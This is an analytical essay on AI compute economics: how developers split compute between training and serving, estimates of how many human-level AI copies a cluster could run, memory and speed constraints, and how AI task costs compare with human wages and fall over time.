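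| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2026 Anthropic row comes from the company's IPO filing, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI compiled the figures for Anthropic in 2025 and for the two Chinese companies, and the OpenAI rows are also based on its estimates.

OpenAI's even split in 2025 between research computing and running its models doesn't confirm the argument, because the argument concerns the training of one model and most research computing goes to experiments. If final training runs again took only a tenth of research computing, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on running its models in 2025 as on training them. The argument could perhaps extend to experiments, since researchers who find a better method also make models cheaper to run, but nobody has measured how much a given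 amount of spending on experiments lowers the cost of running models.

By contrast, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing, possibly because the company is growing. A company might spend equal amounts on training each model and on running it, but pay for the training a year before the customers arrive. If its spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's roughly has, it spends four times as much on training as on running models in any given year, so serving customers takes only 20% of its computing. Under the same policy, a company with stable sales would split its spending evenly.

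Developers also choose how to divide their computing between serving customers and building better models. Anthropic had more demand than its computing could meet, so it could have chosen to use more of its chips to serve customers. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a blog post from July 2026, suggests that leading developers don't want serving to take up most of their computing, because that would amount to admitting that better models weren't worth the investment.

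The two columns also overlap. Research computing includes a good deal of inference, because models write artificial training data, attempt problems during reinforcement learning and do some of the developers' own work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If copies of a human-level system did most of the research, running them would be a large part of the cost of building the next system.

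For the two leading companies, the research and serving bills are within a factor of three of each other. The average cost of a worker-year is F/N + r, where F is the fixed cost, N is the number of worker-years, and r is the running cost of one worker-year. When the fixed cost equals the total running cost, F/N equals r, so the average cost is twice the running cost. On Anthropic's figures for early 2026, research computing was about 2.5 times the serving bill, so the average cost was about 3.5 times the running cost, excluding salaries.

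Customers pay more than it costs to run the system. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, so they paid nearly seven times the running cost. Estimates of a copy's cost based on a developer's prices will therefore be too high for the developer itself, which can run copies for its own use at cost.

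## How many copies could the developer run at once?

The number of copies a training cluster can run after training depends on how many tokens per second the cluster can generate and how many one copy must generate to do a person's work.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and writing one token takes 2N. A cluster that completes the training in t seconds can therefore write, if it stays equally busy:

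(6ND/t) ÷ 2N = 3D/t tokens per second

If each copy has to write s tokens per second, then:

number of copies = 3D / (t × s)

Suppose D is 10 trillion tokens, t is 10 million seconds (about 116 days) and s is 10. The cluster can then generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies.

The number of copies doesn't depend on the size of the model. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same data in the same time, needs ten times as much hardware for training. Each copy also needs ten times as much hardware to run, so the larger cluster still runs 300,000 copies. The number doesn't depend on the speed or price of the chips either, so people can estimate it for a system nobody has built yet.

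Tom Davidson used nearly the same numbers for GPT-4 in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a blog post from 2023. He started from an outside estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations for the training, assumed that it took four months, and concluded that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on about 300,000 tasks at once. He then supposed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the model before. More data means more copies, so the count rises to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. (OpenAI built the real GPT-5 differently. Epoch AI thinks it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, while Davidson's figures imply about 500 billion for GPT-4.)

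The rate of 10 tokens per second comes from Davidson's definition of expert-level AI, in which each token is worth as much as 0.1 seconds of an expert's thought. A system that needed 1,000 tokens to match each second of an expert's thought wouldn't meet this definition, however good its final answers were. But the first human-level system could well work that way, and then far fewer copies could run on the cluster at once.

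### Other estimates based on training

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He described this as enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

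That is a total amount of work, so the number of copies the cluster could run at once depends on how long the training took. If training took a year, the cluster could run about 300 million copies. If it took 116 days, the cluster must have been faster and could run about a billion.

Karnofsky's system takes about 33,000 times as much computing to train as Davidson's GPT-4, but only ten times as much to run each copy. If parameters and data grew together in the usual way, a training run of that size would produce a model that needs about 180 times as much computing to run as GPT-4, and the cluster could run about 55 million copies instead of a billion. Karnofsky based his figure for running each copy on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses biology as a guide to how much computing AI will need. He chose a tenth of the report's central figure, to fit a scenario in which human-level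 AI arrives around 2036.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates the number of copies from the measured speed of a chip. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and Meta's training cluster had about 24,000 of these chips. If each copy generated 40 tokens per second, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter model at the time. Each token from that model takes nearly six times as much arithmetic, so the cluster could run only about 200,000 copies of it.

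In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the computing used to train a very powerful AI to be enough to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. At Davidson's rate, even a million copies at ten times human speed would write 100 million tokens per second, 33 times as many as the cluster in the example can write. To run that many, the developer would need 33 times as much training data, a much shorter training run or more chips.

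*Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor's project for a 2024 course on AI governance, gives the widest range. Its estimates for 2030, made using several methods, run from tens of thousands of workers to billions.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor's lowest estimate assumes that the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to generate one token stays at GPT-3's level, about 900 billion to one. With a 100-day training run and workers who each need 5.3 tokens per second, that gives about 20,000 workers. This is the same as putting GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens into the formula, although leading models in 2024 used more than 30 times as many. They liked this method least.

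Their highest answer, about 6 billion copies, comes from assuming that a token in 2030 costs no more to write than one from GPT-4, even though the training run is 9,000 times larger. They took this assumption from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who pointed out that customers' prices hadn't risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But if the model stays the same size, all the extra training has to go into more data, and 9,000 times GPT-4's data is far more text than anyone is likely to have. Better methods could keep running costs down for a few years, but they seem unlikely to hold costs flat while training grows that much.

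Two other methods give answers in between. The first gives 22 million workers, assuming that a human-level system needs 10^15 operations per second, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. The second starts from a projected 102 million H100-equivalents at one company, each producing 2.56 tokens per second, and gives 20 to 225 million workers, depending on how many tokens a worker needs.

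### Epoch AI's 7 million workers

Other estimates start with the computing power a developer already uses to run its models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 was writing. OpenAI had roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. After allowing for the time these chips spend waiting, Epoch AI put their output at about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

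An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens for each. It added a quarter for software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models, which brought the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Its median estimate from the two methods combined was 19 trillion.

It then converted tokens into human working days in two ways. The first used the speed of thought. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day contains around 240,000 tokens, and GPT-5's output equals that of 80 million people.

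But a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. The second conversion is therefore based on tests by METR, a research group that measures how long software tasks take people and whether AI can do them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day is the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two conversions gave the median of 7 million.

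The estimate covers only the tasks AI could already do. OpenAI couldn't have replaced 7 million employees, because GPT-5 failed at many parts of their jobs no matter how much computing it used. A future human-level system on the same hardware wouldn't have this limitation, but it could need a quite different number of tokens for each task.

Epoch AI also tried the brain comparison. Dividing 10^25 operations a day by a brain running at 10^15 per second gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its main estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller. Part of that gap arises because the comparison counts brains that run day and night, each of which would do the work of three people on eight-hour days. If both estimates are counted in eight-hour days, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 20.

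The brain is a poor guide to how many copies could run, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to match it. The lowest figure Sotala cites for simulating a brain is 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100 copies, though a full simulation may use far more computing than the same work requires.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled twice in the fourteen months since October 2025. If OpenAI's capacity for running models has grown as fast, and each task still takes the same number of tokens, the earlier figure of 7 million rises to roughly 28 million for 2026. The number of tokens per task has probably risen, though, because newer models do longer tasks and often reason at greater length.

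### The same estimates in tokens per second

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a copy. Lermen's example has 10,000 AI agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens per second on current chips. If a person writes ten tokens per second, those agents match the output of a million people.

The same problem arises in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. Dean expected a leading company at the end of 2027 to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. The detailed calculation gives somewhat lower figures for the end of the year, with 600,000 copies writing 430 tokens per second, up from 300,000 writing 230 per second in early 2027.

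| Estimate | Tokens per second | Copies or workers as stated | Workers at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Obsolescence, GPT-4 | 3 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Lermen, example for 2026 | 10 million | 10,000 | 1 million |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, Llama 3 70B | 48 million | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 69 million | 300,000 | 6.9 million |
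| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 220 million | 7 million | 22 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 258 million | 600,000 | 26 million |
| Stewart Hunter and Taylor, chip method for 2030 | 261 million | 20 to 225 million | 26 million |

The stated numbers differ by a factor of more than 20,000, but the token rates differ by a factor of less than 100. The last three rows are very close, but this is partly luck, because Epoch AI's estimate uses under half a million H100-equivalents and a fairly small model, while the 2030 estimate uses 102 million and a model 100 times the size of GPT-4.

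### How many tokens make a worker?

The choice of s affects the answer more than almost anything else. The table applies several published conversions to the cluster in the first example, which generates 3 million tokens per second.

| Standard for one worker | Tokens per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Typing speed | 1.2 | 2.6 million |
| Inner monologue, Aschenbrenner's figure | 1.7 | 1.8 million |
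| Reading speed | 5.3 | 570,000 |
| Thinking speed, Epoch AI's figure | 8.4 | 360,000 |
| Davidson's definition | 10 | 300,000 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, fewest tokens | 28 | 110,000 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, most tokens | 280 | 11,000 |

Human typing, reading and thinking speeds are a poor guide to how much an AI must write to do the same job. A programmer may think about a bug for ten minutes and then type one line, while an AI may write out 50 wrong ideas before reaching the same line. The METR figures are better evidence because they come from an AI completing actual tasks, but they cover only one model and one kind of work. Epoch AI notes that in translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest.

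So s could be below 1 for one occupation and in the hundreds for another. Stewart Hunter and Taylor allow for this by assuming that each AI token does less work. If it does a thousandth as much as a token of human thought, their chip method's estimate of 50 million workers at reading speed falls to 50,000. For a first human-level system that relies on long reasoning, the lower counts in the table are more realistic.

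A copy can run around the clock, so it does the work of three people on eight-hour shifts, or about four people on 40-hour weeks. The 300,000 copies in the first example would then equal at least 900,000 workers. Stewart Hunter and Taylor include a factor of three for this. That factor shouldn't be applied to Epoch AI's 7 million, because Epoch AI had already divided 24 hours of output by an eight-hour human day.

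Counting copies as if they were separate people may also overstate what they can do together. In the discussion of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, readers objected that identical copies could share the same blind spots, and that large groups of GPT-4 copies hadn't come close to matching a smarter model. Copies can, however, share whatever one of them learns. These effects matter little when copies do separate jobs, such as answering a million customers, but the simple total is probably too high when a million copies work on one problem.

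### Memory

The formula covers only arithmetic, but how fast a model runs also depends heavily on memory. During training, the computer has the whole text, so each time the chips load the parameters from memory, they can apply them to thousands of tokens at once. But a copy that is writing can't start its next token until it has finished the last one. To avoid spending most of their time waiting on memory, the chips have to generate tokens for many copies at once, one per copy.

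Keeping a chip's arithmetic units busy can take many copies. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and can load about 3.6 trillion bytes per second from memory, or one byte for every 280 operations. A parameter stored in two bytes is used in only two operations per token, or one per byte. The chip therefore has to serve about 280 copies at a time. With a single copy, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

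All these copies can share one set of weights. Davidson acknowledged that OpenAI didn't have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets of GPT-4's weights, but said it wouldn't need them. Each copy does need its own working notes, however. For every token in the text it is working on, the model stores a set of numbers that it consults when it writes later tokens. Engineers call these notes the KV cache. Let M be the usable memory on a group of chips, W the space that the weights take up, and K the space for one copy's notes. Then:

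copies per group = (M − W) / K

Dean gives the example of a hypothetical 2027 chip, really a large package of chips, with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. Setting aside another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes leaves 11 terabytes for notes, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies.

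The figure of 25 gigabytes per copy depends on how many tokens each copy keeps in memory. Dean assumes an average of 20,000, but a copy that writes ten tokens per second for eight hours produces 288,000. Keeping all of them would take 14 times as much memory, so each chip could run only about 30 copies. An operator can have the copy summarise its notes and discard the originals, but the summary might omit a detail that the copy later needs. Dean's figure also seems to assume that the model compresses its notes about tenfold. Without compression, a model with the dimensions Dean gives would need about 250 gigabytes per copy.

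Memory limits also make the number of copies depend on the model's size, which had cancelled out of the formula. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs less arithmetic, but the chips still have to store all of them. According to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, the largest models of late 2025 probably had several trillion parameters. Running them efficiently took several terabytes of fast memory within one closely linked group of chips. An H100 has about 90 gigabytes, so a model with 5 terabytes of weights would fill 56 of them before any copy had stored notes.

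If too few copies fit in memory, the chips spend more time waiting. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 30% of their top speed when running models, while Dean assumes 30 to 40% for training. The formula treats the two rates as equal, so it can overestimate the number of copies. If a cluster trained at 30% and then ran copies at 5%, the 300,000 copies would fall to 50,000. But the rates can also be close, since the 2,000 tokens per second reported for Llama 3 70B imply that the H100 reached about 28% of its top speed. That model is small, and its copies would probably need to work on fairly short texts to reach such a rate.

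### Fewer copies, but faster

A developer can also run fewer copies and make each one faster. Davidson assumed a proportional tradeoff, in which 10 million copies at human speed could become a million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at 100 times. In practice, making each copy ten times faster reduces the number of copies by more than a factor of ten.

In Dean's example, each of the 440,000 copies writes 45 tokens per second, or about 20 million in total. To make them faster, the operator can spread each set of weights over ten chips and have it serve only ten copies. Each copy then writes 1,350 tokens per second, but there are only 1,000 copies, so together they write 1.35 million tokens per second. Making the copies 30 times faster cuts their number by a factor of 440 and their total output by a factor of 15, mainly because the chips must reload the weights for every ten tokens.

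The larger total may be too high, which would make the exchange less unfavourable. Dean's calculation is based on how fast the chips can load data, but generating 20 million tokens per second with a 10-trillion-parameter model would also take 4 × 10^20 operations per second. That is almost exactly the top speed of those thousand chips at the lowest precision, and real systems run well below top speed.

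The trade-off between speed and number of copies matters for estimates that assume many copies running at high speed. Lermen's figure of 1,000 tokens per second is plausible for a single copy, and he cites an Nvidia demonstration in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model exceeded that speed for one user. But dividing a data centre's usual total output by 1,000 would overestimate how many such copies it could run, because a system set up for speed produces less in total. Amodei's millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would be expensive for the same reason. Running fewer, faster copies might still be worthwhile for work whose steps have to happen in order, because a thousand fast copies could finish it long before 440,000 slow ones.

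### How much of the hardware would run copies?

The formula counts only the chips used for the final training run. A large developer has many more, since it also serves customers and runs experiments. Dean estimates that OpenAI was using about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, roughly 5 to 12 times as many as Epoch AI's estimate for the GPT-4.5 training run. If OpenAI had switched all of them to running copies, the number of copies would have risen by the same factor.

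The developer would have had little reason to run copies on all of its training hardware. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to estimates that assume this, because the developer would have nothing left to train the next model on. Its very rough guess is that a developer would spend about 60% of its computing on customers, 30% on training the next model and 10% on experiments. Dean's forecast for late 2027 gives only 13% to customers and 6% to running AI researchers, with most of the rest going to training, experiments and generating artificial training data.

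These shares apply to the whole fleet of chips, so they change the count less than they might seem to. If the fleet is ten times the size of the training cluster and a fifth of it runs copies, the developer can run twice as many copies as the formula gives, or 600,000 in the first example. Working around the clock, those copies would equal 1.8 million workers at ten tokens per second, or between 65,000 and 650,000 at the rates GPT-5 needed on METR's tasks.

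If the chips were also only one-sixth as busy when running copies as when training, the range would fall to between 11,000 and 110,000 copies. Even 11,000 is about the number of people employed by all the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000. The developer could run ten times as many copies of a system trained on ten times as much data in the same time, but they would still be a small addition to a world workforce of several billion.

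## Could the first human-level system cost more to run than a person, and for how long?

A human-level system that needs a lot of computing for each task could cost more to run than the person it would replace. The philosopher Toby Ord argued this in February 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. At the time, employees at the leading companies were saying that much bigger training runs had brought only modest gains over GPT-4. OpenAI had recently shown that its o1 model got better at mathematics when it used more computing on each problem. Ord asked what would change if most further progress came that way.

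If every task takes a hundred times as much computing, the chips a developer used for training can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A cluster that could have run 300,000 copies would run 3,000, and work that would have cost $1 an hour would cost $100.

Based on earlier trends, Ord would have expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour. Developers could have hired them out at a large profit and repeatedly used that profit to rent more chips and run more copies. Each tenfold increase in inference raises the running cost by up to ten times, which weakens that loop. He thought there might even be a period when human-level systems existed but cost more than the people who could do the same work. During that period, safety researchers could study the systems and world leaders could see them demonstrated before the systems had much effect on the economy.

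### Counting inference as 0.7 of training

Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The 0.7 in Ord's rule comes from earlier studies, including the one by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Under Ord's rule, ten times more inference is worth about five times more pre-training, and a hundred times more inference is worth about 25 times more.

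Applied in reverse, the rule implies that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training (two orders of magnitude) takes 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of roughly 720. The bigger training run would raise running costs only about tenfold, so getting the improvement from inference alone costs about 70 times as much per task as getting it from pre-training.

Extra computing at inference can substitute for training only up to a point. Ord notes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual computing might waste most of it. Developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI showed that its o3 model was still improving when it used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

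Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check and with work that takes people a long time. An operator can use a thousand times the usual computing on a hard proof and the usual amount on everything else. If one task in a hundred needs a thousand times more computing, the average cost rises elevenfold, and the number of copies the operator can run falls to about a tenth. Ord's hundredfold cut in copies assumes that every task needs the extra computing, which is true of few real jobs.

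### What an hour of AI work cost in 2025

When Ord first made the argument, he had no figures for what AI work cost compared with human work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he tried to extract some from METR's tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps.

METR rates each model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.1's horizon was about two hours. Ord divided the cost of running a model on a task as long as its horizon by the task's length, which gives something like an hourly wage.

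Ord couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR wants to know the best a model can do and so keeps spending until the results stop improving, and sometimes long after that. Instead he used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which plotted several models' time horizons against the money spent per task. Both axes were logarithmic, so every fixed hourly rate appeared as a straight line with the same slope. For each model, Ord found the lowest hourly rate whose line touched the model's curve, and called the point where they met the model's "sweet spot". Beyond that point, doubling the spending less than doubles the length of task the model can do.

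Costs at the sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3, while the human engineers in METR's data cost about $120 an hour. Ord found that costs rose steeply for longer tasks.

| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its curve flattens |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
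| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Software engineer | $120 | About the same |

GPT-5 therefore costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one. A task at the limit of o3's ability costs $525, while an engineer would charge $180. o3 also fails at half of these tasks, so if someone can spot the failures and run it again, each success costs $1,050 on average.

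Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best AI work was growing exponentially. If so, METR's trend would predict when AI can first do a task, but AI would become affordable for that task only later, and this delay would grow.

He acknowledged that the data were thin. The chart covered only a few models. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from the price of o1, an expensive older one, so the newer models' true costs could be several times lower. Some models didn't submit an answer until they had almost run out of budget, which distorted the ends of their curves. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of the work the following February, Ord described the evidence as weak and the trend as noisy.

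Measuring AI's cost at a 50% success rate makes it look cheaper than it would be in many jobs. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are costly or hard to detect. In a simple model Ord has used, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. Ord also mentions another analysis, which he finds fairly convincing, where the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Its figures for 99% reliability differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so nobody really knows what highly reliable AI work costs.

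### Bigger tasks or worse value?

In *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates two causes of the rising cost of running AI. One is that the tasks are larger, and the other is that AI costs more relative to what a person would cost. He thinks only the second is a problem.

Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $6, and the next does an eight-hour task for $48. The bill has risen eightfold, but an engineer at $120 an hour would have charged $120 and $960, so the AI costs 5% as much as the engineer both times. That percentage could stay the same indefinitely as tasks get longer. If the second task had instead cost $480, the AI would have gone from 5% to 50% of the engineer's cost, and another increase like that would make it more expensive than the engineer. Only this second kind of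 growth, in which the AI's cost rises faster than the engineer's, supports Ord's worry.

Redwood Research also analyzed METR's data in more detail to check which kind had been happening. For each model, it took completed tasks near the model's time horizon and divided the AI's cost by what a person would cost for the same task. For recent leading models the ratio was typically about 3%, or $3.60 for work that would take an engineer an hour, and it hadn't risen from one generation to the next. Time horizons doubled about every three months even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

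These figures are far below Ord's because he divides the maximum spending allowed per task by the model's time horizon. The time horizon depends partly on how the model does on much longer tasks, which need a bigger budget. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, but its typical successful run on a task of that length cost $1.29. The $525 for o3 is therefore closer to a spending limit than to a typical cost.

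The newer analysis is better evidence because it uses the cost of individual runs. But it probably understates the cost of AI, because it counts only successful runs, and models are likely to succeed most often on tasks that need little computing. Some reasoning models, including o1 and o3, are expensive to run even when they fail.

It also leaves out the human work needed alongside the AI's. Suppose half of all attempts fail, a failure costs as much as a success, and an engineer needs six minutes to check each attempt at a one-hour task. Each success then takes two attempts on average, which cost $7.20 in computing and $24 in checking. The total, $31.20, is about a quarter of the $120 the engineer would have charged to do the task, but most of it is wages. METR's tasks also have clear instructions, whereas people in most jobs spend part of their time finding out what the task is.

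Ben West raised a different objection in the discussion with Tremlett and Ord. Ord's comparison uses a constant hourly wage, so a two-hour task counts as worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task. But a model that can finish a whole project may be worth much more to a customer than one that can do each part separately, and the customer might pay a higher hourly rate for it.

### The same ability gets cheaper

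Even if the first human-level system is expensive to run, the cost may fall. Jean-Stanislas Denain, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), points out that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out. Ord's data therefore can't show how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper afterwards.

Denain describes several reasons why the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls. Developers learn to train smaller models that match older, larger ones, to produce each token with less computing, and to make models reason more briefly. New chips also do more computing for the same money. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting could get the same score with about 5 million. Each of those tokens cost more,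 so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Distillation can also be repeated. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program started with a network that evaluated positions without searching ahead. DeepMind used this network to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations, which made the program a much stronger but much slower player. After this slower version had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's results. The network could then play better without search than before, and DeepMind repeated the process.

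Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Suppose the first AI able to rebuild the web interface of a complicated economic model costs $50,000 to use for the job. With a tenfold annual fall, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

Denain also questions how much of future progress has to come from inference. Ord had compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to around 66%, about half the slope. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and each chart had only a few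 points. In another study, at a much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the slope. Denain's doubts seem reasonable, and the 10,000 figure is too uncertain to support a forecast.

#### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, have the most careful measurements of the decline. They collected old web pages listing the cheapest token prices for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three tests. Multiplying the two gives the cost of taking the whole test, so a model with cheap tokens gets no credit if it needs ten times as many. They then fitted an equation of this form:

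log(cost of the test) = a + b × (score) + c × (time)

The number c measures how fast the cost of reaching a given score changes. They first transform the scores, because a score can't go above 100%. Their main results use only models that beat every earlier model on either price or score, since a sensible customer would ignore the rest.

| Test | Yearly fall in cost, all developers | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
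|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models | Too few models |

The last two columns are an attempt to separate the causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing, and a fall in that price mostly reflects better technology. Prices for other models may also fall because their developers are cutting profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues then divided the fall in open-weight prices by the improvement in hardware, about 1.4 times a year. They estimate that the remaining fall, roughly threefold, comes from better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation.

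A cut in profit margins doesn't help a developer that runs copies for its own use. Its costs fall only with better algorithms and chips, which together cut them by a factor of about 4.6 a year, just below the 5 to 10 range.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated much faster declines, with prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4's score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. But these estimates used the price per token, so they didn't account for newer models using more tokens. They also included 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

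The lower figures are uncertain too. When Gundlach and colleagues include every model, prices fall by a factor of only 3.8 a year for science and 7 for mathematics. For software, the test most like a real job, their data are too sparse to rule out no fall in prices at all. The rate also depends on the score, with costs falling by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of science scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. Denain adds that small models trained to imitate large ones do better on standard tests than in ordinary use, so tests may exaggerate how much the cost of an ability has fallen. Models below a certain size may also be unable to do long, varied work, however good their training.

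The cost of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. That range is rough because only five to seven models per test set records. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the record costs 10 times as much. On the science questions, progress was about half as fast once they held spending fixed, but spending made much less difference on the other two tests.

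The first human-level system will be a record holder when it arrives, so its starting price depends on this rising trend, and the falling one applies only afterwards. The starting price is also hard to predict from older models. METR cites research in which newer models improved mainly by doing more tasks and doing them more reliably, and less by doing the same tasks more efficiently. If no earlier model could do a job, there is no earlier price to extrapolate from. METR has also begun to measure the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports budgets between $0 and $3,300 for six models on one research task.

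### Costs per task in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes each model's average cost per task. In June, it put Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.78 per task on its general index and Claude Fable 5 at $3.25 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Six weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that the new Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5 at a 26% lower cost. If prices kept falling at that pace, they would drop about elevenfold in a year, though two models from one developer are weak evidence for a trend.

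Longer office tasks cost more, at $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5 on one test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Fable 5.1, released in September, cost $10.85 per task on the general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. That figure seems to come from a revised index on which models score lower, so it can't be compared directly with the June figures.

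None of these tests includes a price for human work, but it is easy to calculate how much of an engineer's time each sum would buy.

| Model and test | Cost per task | Engineer's time at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, general index | $1.78 | 53 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5, general index | $3.25 | 1.6 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, later general index | $10.85 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, office work | $17.79 | 8.9 minutes |
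| Claude Fable 5, office work | $22.30 | 11.2 minutes |

Opus 5 is cheaper than the engineer for any office task that would take the engineer more than nine minutes, provided its work is good enough to use. For someone earning $40 an hour, the break-even point is about 27 minutes. By this measure, the leading models still cost much less than professionals for any substantial work they can do.

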